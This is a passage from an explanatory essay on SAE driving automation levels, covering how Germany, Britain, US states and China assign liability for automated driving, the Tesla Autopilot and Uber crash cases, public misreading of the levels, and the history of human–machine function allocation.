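Other documents partly answer this. ISO reports a common view that sleeping is unacceptable at Levels 2 and 3, and says that a Level 3 user may not leave the driver's seat. The United Nations requires the car's screens to stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as a transition demand begins. A phone in her hand would keep playing, and Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices slow people's responses, so a manufacturer has good reason to recommend the built-in screen. What is legal depends on national traffic laws,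 which differ.

Carlson answers Khan that J3016 was meant only to supply common terms. That seems right, but it leaves manufacturers to tell drivers what they may do while the system is driving. BMW's list of permitted activities for Personal Pilot gave drivers instructions they could follow. A manufacturer that permits such activities should also test whether people doing them take over safely, including those who are slow to respond.

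## Attaching legal duties to each role

SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal. Level 3 means that the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road, but it doesn't settle whom the police should fine if the car runs a red light or whom an injured cyclist should sue. On the blog that carries *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, Koopman argues that no government should write the levels into its safety regulations, because J3016 is not a safety standard.

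Legislators have mostly avoided the SAE level numbers but adopted the roles behind them. They had to decide who is responsible for a traffic offence while the system drives, who pays for a crash, and what happens when a person misses a request to take over. Their answers differ, partly because the legal meaning of "driving" can be broader than the everyday one, as *Driving Automation Definitions* warns.

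### Germany: the user is still the driver

German law distinguishes *automated* driving, which needs a driver, from *autonomous* driving, which doesn't. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), equates automated driving with Level 3 and autonomous driving with Level 4.

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), last amended in May 2026, anyone who switches on an automated function and uses it to control the car is a driver, even though she isn't steering. Section 1b allows her to turn away from the traffic and the controls if she stays *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or "ready to perceive", which is close to SAE's receptivity. She has no such permission when using only driver assistance, and according to an evaluation published by the Deutscher Bundestag,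 turning away can still count as negligence.

She must take over without delay when the system requests it, or when she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer hold.

This second duty seems wider than the one in J3016. Suppose heavy rain starts, the feature is not designed for rain, and the system fails to notice. Under SAE's definitions she would have no duty to react, but a German court could find that the noise of the rain on the roof should have prompted her to.

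German law fines people only for conduct that is their own fault. If the car speeds while its driver is lawfully reading, she has a good defence, and the Act does not make anyone else liable for the fine.

Compensation for crashes is simpler for the victim. The *keeper* of the car, usually its owner, is liable even without fault, except in cases of force majeure. The research service explains that a defect in the automation generally doesn't count as force majeure. The driver is also liable unless she proves that she took proper care. Victims can claim directly from the compulsory insurer. The maximum for deaths and injuries in one event is normally €5 million, or €10 million if the use of an automated or autonomous function caused the damage.

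The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. According to the research service, such claims often fail because the insurer can't prove a specific fault in complex software and has limited access to the data. The keeper's insurer may therefore pay for the manufacturer's mistake.

At Level 4 there is no driver, so the Act creates a *technical supervisor*. This must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes, for instance when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, but she must assess each manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, deactivate the system when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition. The vehicle must not carry out any manoeuvre she orders that would endanger people, and it must stop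 safely if it loses its radio link to her.

Her liability is correspondingly lighter than a driver's, since a claimant has to prove that she was at fault. The keeper remains strictly liable, and must also maintain the system and make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. Keepers of vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h are normally exempt from strict liability, but Parliament removed that exemption for vehicles driving autonomously, so the keeper of a slow shuttle like the one in Eiheiji would be strictly liable.

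These Level 4 rules are largely untried. Germany's vehicle authority told the research service in April 2026 that no vehicle yet had a Level 4 operating permit.

### Britain: immunity that runs out

By contrast, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts by releasing the user from most of a driver's criminal liability. Part 2, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), defines the *user-in-charge* as a person who, while an authorised feature is engaged, is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but isn't controlling it. The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives.

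According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a summary by the law firm SHMA, every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which is responsible for how it drives. A vehicle that can travel without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the entity faces regulatory penalties rather than the prosecution a driver would face.

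The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or the car's position if it stops somewhere illegal and the user voluntarily walks away. She also commits an offence if she engages the feature when a careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state. SAE expects a Level 3 user to check the car before engaging the feature, and this offence backs that expectation with criminal law.

She also cannot climb into the back to sleep. She would no longer be in a position to take control, so she would lose the immunity for anything the car did from then on, and the Act would still treat her as the driver. Using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it and no licensed oversight is a separate crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to life if the vehicle kills someone.

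The most important limit on the user's immunity concerns the transition demand, a term Britain shares with UN Regulation 157. The user keeps her immunity during the period allowed for responding. After that, she can be guilty of any later offences unless they result from the car breaching certain requirements of its authorisation. If she takes over in time, she keeps some protection against the consequences of what the car did earlier, provided she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would.

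The burden of proof is also divided. She must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the period hadn't ended. If she argues that the car's breach was to blame, she need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. That seems fair, since the manufacturer is far more likely than she is to have the data.

Civil claims come under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes damage while driving itself, the insurer pays and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

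The user-in-charge provisions were not in force at Royal Assent, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. British courts have therefore not been able to decide where these lines fall.

### The United States: an operator who may be software

American states license drivers and decide most liability questions, while the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles. Florida and Texas have changed who counts as the operator.

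Under Florida's traffic code, the automated driving system is the operator whenever it is engaged, whether or not a person is in the vehicle. This relieves occupants of the operator's traffic duties, but software can't pay a fine or attend a court hearing. A 2017 Texas law instead makes the system's owner the operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic laws, so it doesn't settle who pays after a crash.

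The Texas rule works well for a company that runs its own robotaxis. It is less clear for a private car, whose buyer owns the vehicle but may only license the software. California takes a more direct approach, and from July 2026 its police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

Federal bills in 2026 largely leave these questions to the states. The best known, the SELF DRIVE Act, covers exemptions from vehicle standards and the safety evidence that manufacturers must prepare. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by January 2027 will lapse.

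### International and Chinese rules

UN Regulation 157 specifies the timing of a takeover request, but not who is liable if the driver doesn't respond. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic used to be an obstacle to driverless vehicles because it requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment that took effect in 2022, an automated driving system satisfies this requirement if it complies with the relevant technical rules and national law. Countries that belong to the convention can therefore allow driverless vehicles, but they still have to decide who is legally responsible for them.

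China's first mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 also regulates the vehicle. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that from July 2027 a system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same task. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over, and must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond.

The city of Shenzhen had already set rules on liability in 2022. If a car has a driver, the driver is liable for its offences and for crashes that are the car's fault. If it has no driver, the owner or manager is liable. Whoever pays can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

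### Who answers for what

| Rules | Traffic offence while the system drives | Crash while the system drives | Missed takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Level 3 | User as driver, if personally to blame | Keeper, without fault, and the driver unless she proves due care | User as driver |
| Germany, Level 4 | Supervisor or keeper, for breaching their own duties | Keeper, without fault, and the supervisor if proven at fault | No driver to ask, so the vehicle must stop itself |
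| Britain, with a user-in-charge | Authorised entity | Insurer first, then whoever was responsible | User, for offences after the transition period |
| Britain, without one | Authorised entity, and the operator for failures of oversight | Insurer first, then whoever was responsible | No user to ask |
| Florida | The automated driving system | Whoever a court finds liable | No specific liability rule |
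| Texas | Owner of the automated driving system | Whoever a court finds liable | No specific liability rule |
| Shenzhen | Driver if there is one, otherwise the owner or manager | The same people, with recovery from the manufacturer for defects | Driver |
| UN Regulation 157, China's national standard | Left to other laws | Left to other laws | Left to other laws, but the vehicle must stop or reduce the risk |

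The German and British rules may differ less in practice than they appear to in the table, because an injured person in either country can usually collect from an insurer without first proving whose fault the crash was. The difference matters most to the user, who starts with immunity in Britain but in Germany is still a driver and has to rely on a defence.

### One ignored request in three jurisdictions

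Suppose the commuter's traffic-jam feature asks her to take over at minute 50, and she is too absorbed in her email to respond. The car waits for the required time, turns on its hazard lights and stops in its lane. A van hits it from behind, injuring the van's driver.

In Germany she has breached section 1b, because she was the driver and did not take over when asked. She could face a fine, and possibly a charge of negligently causing injury. If she owns the car, she is also strictly liable as its keeper. Her insurer would pay, and the van driver's own carelessness may reduce his claim. German law requires the car to record requests to take over, so she would have trouble denying that it made one.

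In Britain she is immune from prosecution for anything that happened during the transition period, but the car stopped after it ended. She can therefore be prosecuted as a driver, though only for what she did. Under section 49 a court can't attribute the car's behaviour to her if she didn't bring it about. The prosecution would have to show that sitting there and letting the car stop was an offence, such as careless driving. If the car stopped in a way that breached the relevant authorisation requirements, she would be immune again. The insurer would probably compensate the van driver and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

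Under Florida law, the system was the operator while it was engaged, so it is not obvious which person, if any, would get a traffic ticket for stopping in the lane. The injured van driver could still sue the commuter for failing to respond, the car's owner, and the manufacturer if he thought the alert was too weak or the stop badly designed. A jury would divide the fault among them and him. Under a rule Florida adopted in 2023, he would generally recover nothing if the jury assigned him more than half the fault.

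The commuter missed the same alert each time, but only Britain specifies when her legal position changes. That makes its rule the easiest to explain to a user in advance. It also makes the length of the transition period extremely important, because a period too short for ordinary people would turn many of them into offenders.

### Benavides v. Tesla: shared fault at Level 2

A supervising driver has no such immunity. Even so, an American jury in 2025 did not put all the blame on a driver who had stopped supervising.

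On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Carrier Management (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a dropped phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and the two people beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee was still the driver and Florida's rule about automated driving systems didn't apply. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible, and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers better and kept them from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. J3016 makes such restrictions optional.

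The jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, a total of $42.6 million. That implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. It concluded that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive.

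Tesla asked for a new trial or a judgment in its favour. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla complained that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict.

Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026, when its supporters filed their arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to a legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. They want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.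 That limit would cut the $200 million in punitive damages to about $128 million if applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, but would not reduce it if applied to the total losses.

The Chamber reasonably argues that manufacturers need to know in advance which safeguards the law expects. But if industry practice were a complete defence, carmakers could avoid liability for weak driver monitoring as long as all of their systems were weak. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026, so the appeal is the most likely source of a clearer rule.

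If the verdict survives, it will be compatible with J3016. McGee had the driver's role and neglected it. The jury also considered whether Tesla should have foreseen that neglect and done more to prevent it, which is a question about the design of the role.

### The Uber test driver

In the earlier prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez, by contrast, the criminal blame fell on one person. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was the only person in an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber was developing a driverless system, but during the test Vasquez had a driver's job. She had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

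The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board found that the test driver's failure to watch the road was the probable cause. It also found serious faults at Uber. Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. It had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier and supervised its test drivers poorly.

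In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much the company's choices should have reduced her responsibility.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can likewise absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little real control, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both,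 public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the machines had given them confusing information.

The Uber case fits this description only partly. Vasquez had working brakes, and watching the road was her job. An attentive person could probably have prevented the death, so she had more control than the people in Elish's examples. But Uber chose to have one person do a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, and it removed a safeguard that might have compensated. It seems right that Vasquez bore some of the blame, but hard to justify that she bore all of it in criminal law.

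Britain's immunity directly addresses Elish's problem. It protects the user while she has no reason to be in control, and section 49 limits what a prosecutor can blame on her afterwards. Some risk remains at the handover, when she may have only seconds to understand a situation the system couldn't handle. German law leaves the user more exposed, because she has to prove she was careful if someone sues her as the driver.

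Koopman would go further than either country. He holds that a Level 3 system must be fully responsible for safety whenever it is engaged, and that if anyone blames the driver for a crash then, the feature was not really Level 3. If the driver is slow to respond, the system must still do something reasonable. SAE's definition does not require this much, and Koopman concedes that such a system would arguably be a basic form of Level 4. His rule would be simple for users, but it would make Level 3 harder to build and probably rarer.

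He and Widen have also proposed giving the "computer driver" a duty of care. If a system drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, the manufacturer would be liable as a human driver would. A victim would then have to show, for example, that the car ran a red light, but would not have to find the faulty line of code, which is the kind of proof German insurers struggle to produce. China's new standard uses a similar benchmark, the attentive human driver, but to approve vehicles rather than to compensate victims. The comparison is easy to make for a red light and much harder for mistakes that no human would make, such as braking hard for a shadow.

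The proposal would do less for Level 2, where the human is still driving. For those systems, Koopman wants manufacturers to show that ordinary people can do the job they are given. His example is an advertisement in which drivers clap along to a song while the car steers. A company that broadcasts it should have data showing that a driver can get her hands back on the wheel in time if the system makes its worst mistake mid-clap, and it should not be able to blame her for clapping.

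Manufacturers can fairly reply that no design will stop every driver from reaching for a phone, and that a driver who expects someone else to pay may take less care. Shared fault addresses both objections better than a rule that puts all the blame on one side. In the Key Largo case, McGee bore two-thirds of the blame, and Tesla still had a reason to improve its monitoring. If a company has one employee approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day and she approves a harmful one, the company should expect fault to be divided similarly, because it decided how many actions she had to check.

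## Publishing a level without implying a safety ranking or a roadmap

SAE International states that its driving levels imply no order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. It adds that a level is not a judgement of how well a system performs. A car advertised as Level 3 is therefore not necessarily safer than one advertised as Level 2, or a few years ahead of it.

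### Numbers as names and numbers as ranks

The committee calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". On a *nominal* scale the numbers are only names. Bus route 5 goes somewhere different from route 4, but it isn't faster or better, and the city could swap the two numbers without losing any information. On an *ordinal* scale the numbers give an order, as finishing places in a race do, so swapping second and third place would change the result. An ordinal scale doesn't measure the gaps between places, and the runner in second may have finished a second or an hour ahead of the runner in third.

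The SAE levels are ordered by the person's share of the driving, not by safety or release date. They fail the bus-route test because if SAE swapped the numbers 1 and 4, each definition would still make sense, but the sequence would no longer show how much of the work the person has left. They are more like shoe sizes, where a size 9 is longer than a size 8 but not necessarily better made. "Nominal" is therefore slightly too strong, since it implies that the levels have no order, but the committee's longer sentence about merit, sophistication and deployment is correct.

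### How the standard encourages the misreading

SAE's choice of names makes things worse. The sequence from "partial" through "conditional" and "high" to "full" suggests increasing completeness, so a system labeled "partial" seems to lack something. The section headings in J3016 read "Level or Category 3", and "category" would not have suggested a progression, but hardly anyone uses it.

In explaining how it adapted the German levels, the committee writes that it described "categorical distinctions that provide for a step-wise progression through the levels". It probably meant that each level differs from the one below by a definite change, but "progression" is an odd word for a scale that doesn't imply an order of deployment.

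SAE International has sent this mixed message since it first published the levels. It advertised the same step-wise progression on one side of a public summary sheet, *Automated Driving* (2014), and wrote on the other that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction". Seven years and three revisions later, the committee was still explaining that the numbers are not ranks, which suggests that the explanation wasn't working.

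### The roadmap objection

Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked on Google's self-driving car, criticized the levels in Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's “levels” of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018). NHTSA published its own numbered levels before SAE did, when, according to Templeton, none of the stages existed. In his view, the numbering turned a guess into a prediction that companies would build the levels in order and that driverless cars would build on driver assistance.

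Carmakers liked the idea because they were good at driver assistance. But when Nevada, at Google's urging, wrote the first rules for driverless cars, the same carmakers insisted that the law did not apply to them, and Nevada exempted their assistance systems.

Templeton suspects that the levels played a small part in fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, because a driver who thinks she has "almost a robocar" may stop watching the road. He offers no evidence that any of these drivers had the levels in mind, and he also blames carmakers' publicity. He worries, more plausibly, that people who see Autopilot as a lower level of the same technology may count its crashes against driverless taxis, which fail in different ways.

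Templeton also mocks the idea of defining a car by what the human does, comparing it to defining the "horseless carriage" by the role of the horse. But a driver, unlike a horse, needs to know whether they can stop watching the road. Templeton would separate driver assistance from driverless cars and sort the driverless ones by where they can operate, such as highways or slow city streets. He would leave out Level 3 because he expected it to be "a footnote of history". He may turn out to be right, but BMW's customers still needed to know their role while they had the feature.

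Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, social researchers who interviewed developers of self-driving cars, argue more broadly in Technology and Society that a scheme that points in one direction, without showing whether the destination is desirable, "makes for a poor roadmap". The scheme draws companies toward better sensors and more computing power, and away from detailed maps, connections between vehicles and changes to the roads. It also makes Level 5 look like the natural goal, although John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, doubted in 2018 that anyone would ever reach it. Stayton and Stilgoe respond to the claim that the levels are nominal by saying that people don't think about numbered categories that way.

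Stayton and Stilgoe want new classifications to focus on the conditions a system needs. Conditions do deserve more attention. London's Docklands Light Railway, for example, has run without on-board drivers since 1987, using simple automation in a tightly controlled environment. SAE's usage specification already includes conditions, though publishers usually leave them out. But conditions can't replace roles, because a driver who knows that a feature works on motorways below 60 km/h still doesn't know whether she may read while using it.

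### What consumers make of the levels

Most consumer studies have tested whether people can recognise kinds of automation or state their own role, not whether they read the level numbers as ranks.

The market research firm JD Power (2021) asked Americans which of seven descriptions fit a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". It counted two answers as correct, based on SAE's Levels 4 and 5, and 37% of respondents chose one of them, compared with about 29% expected from random guessing.

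Koopman called this "a nonsense question" in Streetsblog's *Op-Ed*. SAE International discourages the term "self-driving", assigns levels to features rather than vehicles, and reserves "full" automation for Level 5, so one of the two accepted answers was wrong. Koopman asked what hope the average consumer had if the study's specialists in surveys, vehicle technology and consumer education couldn't get the terms right. He considers J3016 the wrong tool for educating the public and would instead explain who is responsible for what in a way people can understand from a single picture.

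Wendling partly agrees. She told SAE International (2021) that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public". She also said the committee had tried to draw the levels but found no correct way to picture the work of watching and responding. Her point about the audience is a weak defence, because the committee's own guiding principles call for the document to be useful in the media and public discourse.

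Public knowledge has improved since then. JD Power surveyed 2,898 American vehicle owners in April 2026 for *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), and 58% correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. But the firm's index of comfort with fully automated vehicles stayed at 39 out of 100.

People also seem to sort automation more coarsely than SAE does. In *Levels of Driving Automation from a User's Perspective*, Radlmayr, Homans and Bengler (2019) asked 247 people to rate how automated 20 driving functions were on a seven-point scale. The ratings fell into three groups rather than five or six. This scale imposed an order on the answers, so the study could not show whether people would have ranked the functions unprompted.

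The most worrying result comes from *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving* (Metz, Wörle and Neukum, 2024), which gave 211 members of a German test-driver panel a description of Level 3 and asked which of four systems it fitted. About half read SAE's description, and the rest read one that BASt had written for ordinary users.

| System | Actual level | Correct answers |
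|---|---|---|
| Traffic Jam Pilot and City Pilot | 3 | About 75% |
| Robo-Taxi | 4 | 57% |
| Motorway Pilot | 2 | 42% |

Most participants therefore mistook a feature they would have to supervise for one they could leave alone. The name "Motorway Pilot" may have contributed to this. BASt's description worked no better than SAE's, so plainer wording is not enough by itself.

Reminding people of their role when they switch a feature on may work better. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 BASt employees videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. Some participants saw names in the style of car advertising, such as "Ultimate Pilot" for Level 3. The others saw the same system called "Automated Mode", with the message "You may disengage, remain available for takeover". Participants who saw the descriptive displays answered 73%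 of questions about their role correctly, compared with 50% for those who saw the advertising names.

None of the participants worked in automotive engineering, but employees of a road research institute aren't typical drivers. The experiment also changed the names and added the reminders at the same time, so it can't show which helped. Both groups did fairly badly on the Level 4 system.

A higher level doesn't always impress people, either. In *Attitudes Toward Four Levels of Self-Driving Technology Among Elderly Drivers*, older drivers rated vehicles at Levels 2 to 5, and their ratings for safety, trustworthiness and five other qualities fell as automation increased. The ratings probably reflect opinions of the vehicles more than interpretations of the level numbers, but a carmaker that advertises a high level to suggest safety may still put some buyers off.

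### The order in which companies built the levels

Press coverage is clearer evidence that people read the scale as a ladder. When BMW replaced Level 3 with Level 2 in the 7 Series, Carscoops called the change a "downgrade", and electrive wrote that it might at first look like "a step backwards".

BMW can offer the new system in 60 countries instead of one, and charges €1,450 for it in the iX3, about a quarter of what Personal Pilot cost. The driver is no longer allowed to look away, but she can now use the system at normal motorway speeds. Whether that is a step backwards depends on what she wanted from the car.

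Mercedes-Benz had already shelved Drive Pilot, its own Level 3 feature. According to InsideEVs, Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year in the United States and worked only on certain highways, by day and in good weather. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes reconsidered the feature's value to customers and the difficulty of certifying it state by state. Its replacement is a supervised system that Mercedes calls "Level 2++". According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW and Mercedes had been the only companies offering Level 3 in Germany. Neither has ruled out offering it again, and BMW is still developing it, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026).

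Mercedes may now skip Level 3. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes a "level 4-ready architecture" in the new S-Class, intended for future robotaxis. The S-Class, which lost its Level 3 feature, could therefore carry passengers at Level 4 while private owners supervise it at Level 2.

Early development did not follow the order of the levels either. Templeton points out that prototypes completed driverless races organised by DARPA, the American military research agency, in 2005 and 2007, when teams could send their cars only an order to abort. The first commercial product he lists is the Navia, a slow Level 4 shuttle with no controls for a driver. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, came later and used entirely different technology. Google considered a highway car that a person would sometimes drive, then chose a driverless city taxi, and most companies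 outside the car industry also went straight to driverless projects.

Tesla now runs a Level 4 taxi service with a car model that it also sells with Level 2 software, although Templeton doubted that driver assistance could gradually improve into a driverless car. Some companies do move up the levels, but others start near the top or move back down, so a company's current level is a poor guide to what it will sell next.

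### Why the committee avoids "autonomous"

SAE International does not use the word "autonomous" for any level. Roboticists had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but people gradually extended it to almost anything automated. Some people now apply it only to Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states apply it to roughly Level 3 and above, so a driver who hears that her car is autonomous can't tell whether she has to watch the road.

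The word "autonomous" also obscures how much a car depends on others. If a vehicle relies on outside sources for important data, the committee would call it "cooperative" instead. Lawyers use autonomy to mean self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves, since they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Avoiding the word makes it easier to notice the people involved, including those who might be responsible for a crash. Calling an AI agent "autonomous" has the same problem, because the word doesn't show who set the agent's goal or who checks its work.

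Templeton prefers the roboticists' usage. He argues that a dishwasher is automated, so the public would understand the difference better if people called Waymo's car autonomous and Tesla's automated. He jokes that a truly autonomous car would have its own preference about where to go. BASt also publicly uses "autonomous" for Levels 4 and 5, much as German law does for Level 4. This seems harmless because BASt also says that the person in autonomous mode is a passenger and may sleep. The word causes more trouble when a publisher doesn't state the person's role.

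### Wording a publisher can use

A publisher should state the person's role first, then the conditions in which the feature works and who takes over when it can't continue, and the level number last. BMW launched Personal Pilot as having "Level 3 capability", which makes the level sound like a measure of skill.

A bad sentence about it would be: "With Level 3 autonomy, the 7 Series goes a step beyond the safety of Level 2 cars."

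A good published description of a level would be, "While Personal Pilot is on, you may look away from the road, but you must take over within seconds if the car prompts you or obviously fails. Personal Pilot works only on motorways in Germany, at up to 60 km/h, and not in rain or wintry weather (SAE Level 3)."

The bad sentence applies the level to the whole car and makes an unsupported safety claim. The good one is too long for a headline, but "Eyes-off driving in slow motorway traffic" would fit and still describe the role. Phrases such as "only Level 2" and "the next level" again present the levels as steps from worse to better. If a company has announced a new product, the publisher can name the product and its release date instead of predicting a higher level.

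Safety evidence belongs in a separate statement that gives the number of crashes, what counted as a crash, the distance driven, the types of road and the comparison group. If the manufacturer has published no such figures, the publisher should say so. Since even BASt's plain description confused many people, it is also worth showing the draft to a few drivers and asking whether they could read a book while the feature is on, and whether they could sleep.

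## Deciding who should do what: lists of abilities and assigned responsibility

SAE International's levels describe how a designer has divided the work between a person and a system, but they don't help the designer choose a division. The designer had to decide that the commuter would watch the road with highway assistance on but could read her email with the traffic-jam feature on. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this decision *function allocation*. The oldest method is to compare what people and machines do well. A later one is to consider who will be accountable for the result.

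### The 1951 list

Around 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board was planning a new air traffic control system, and it paid for a plan of research on the people who would operate it. Ten psychologists wrote the plan under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked what people should do and what machines should do, and summarised their answer in two lists:

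| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
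| Reasoning from particular cases to general principles | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries were supported by measurements. The human eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night. But in tests, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and an automatic pilot would have responded much faster. For other entries, Fitts and colleagues admitted they had little more than informed opinion.

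People later nicknamed the table "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at". According to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), using the table literally means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. The paper cites a 1997 review which found that practitioners still used this technique, or a variant of it, more than any other.

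Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and they wanted designers to consider cost, training and the loss of skills that people rarely practise. They also doubted that people could monitor automatic equipment for long, and suggested that machines should usually monitor people instead. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace.

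### Complementary parties and changed work

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in such lists were "all correct", but he objected to comparing people with machines at all. The comparison requires a designer to describe both in the same terms, such as speed and error rate, and these terms suit machines. Once a human function has been described precisely in these terms, an engineer can probably build a machine to do it better. Designers who use this method therefore tend to replace people with machines in one function after another.

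Jordan thought people and machines complement each other, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. A designer who agrees with him would ask how each can make up for what the other lacks, and might give both a part in the same function.

Fitts came to share some of these doubts. In 1962 he wrote that if a machine can't match people at some function, this only shows how little psychologists understand about how people do it. He called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

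De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 list avoids Jordan's problem because it assigns to people abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as judgement. That was a good answer in 1951, but it gets weaker whenever engineers build a machine with one of those abilities. De Winter and Dodou themselves mention face recognition and machine learning, a form of reasoning from examples. Self-driving cars in cities now do much of the perceiving that the list assigned to people.

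Dekker and Woods made a more radical objection in 2002. They rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, and with it the assumption that a designer can hand part of a person's job to a machine without changing the rest. A driver who switches on highway assistance stops steering but starts supervising, which she may do badly. Her ability to notice hazards while driving manually may therefore be a poor predictor of her ability to notice them while supervising.

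Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how automation can become a good team player, rather than "who does what." *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that Fitts's approach aimed to make people perform as reliably as the machines he compared them with.

### A defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They judge it by six criteria, including simplicity, plausibility and how well it generalises. They conclude that it captures the main regularity in automation, which is that engineers automate a function when a machine does it better. More detailed models include workload, timing and the surrounding organisation, but most apply only to narrow cases, and many have never been used outside the laboratory.

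This pattern has exceptions. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued a safety alert encouraging pilots to fly more themselves. An autopilot may hold a course better than a pilot, but the pilot needs the practice in case the autopilot fails.

In defending the list, De Winter and Dodou also say that its purpose, as a theory, is to explain allocations that engineers have already made, not to guide new ones, which is what a designer most wants from it. The list could explain past allocations well and still be a poor way to decide whether a driver should watch the road.

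They are right about a weakness in the alternatives, though. A designer who is told to make the car a good team player still has to decide whether the car or the driver should look out for stopped vehicles, and to do that she has to compare how well each can do it.

### Scales for sharing a function

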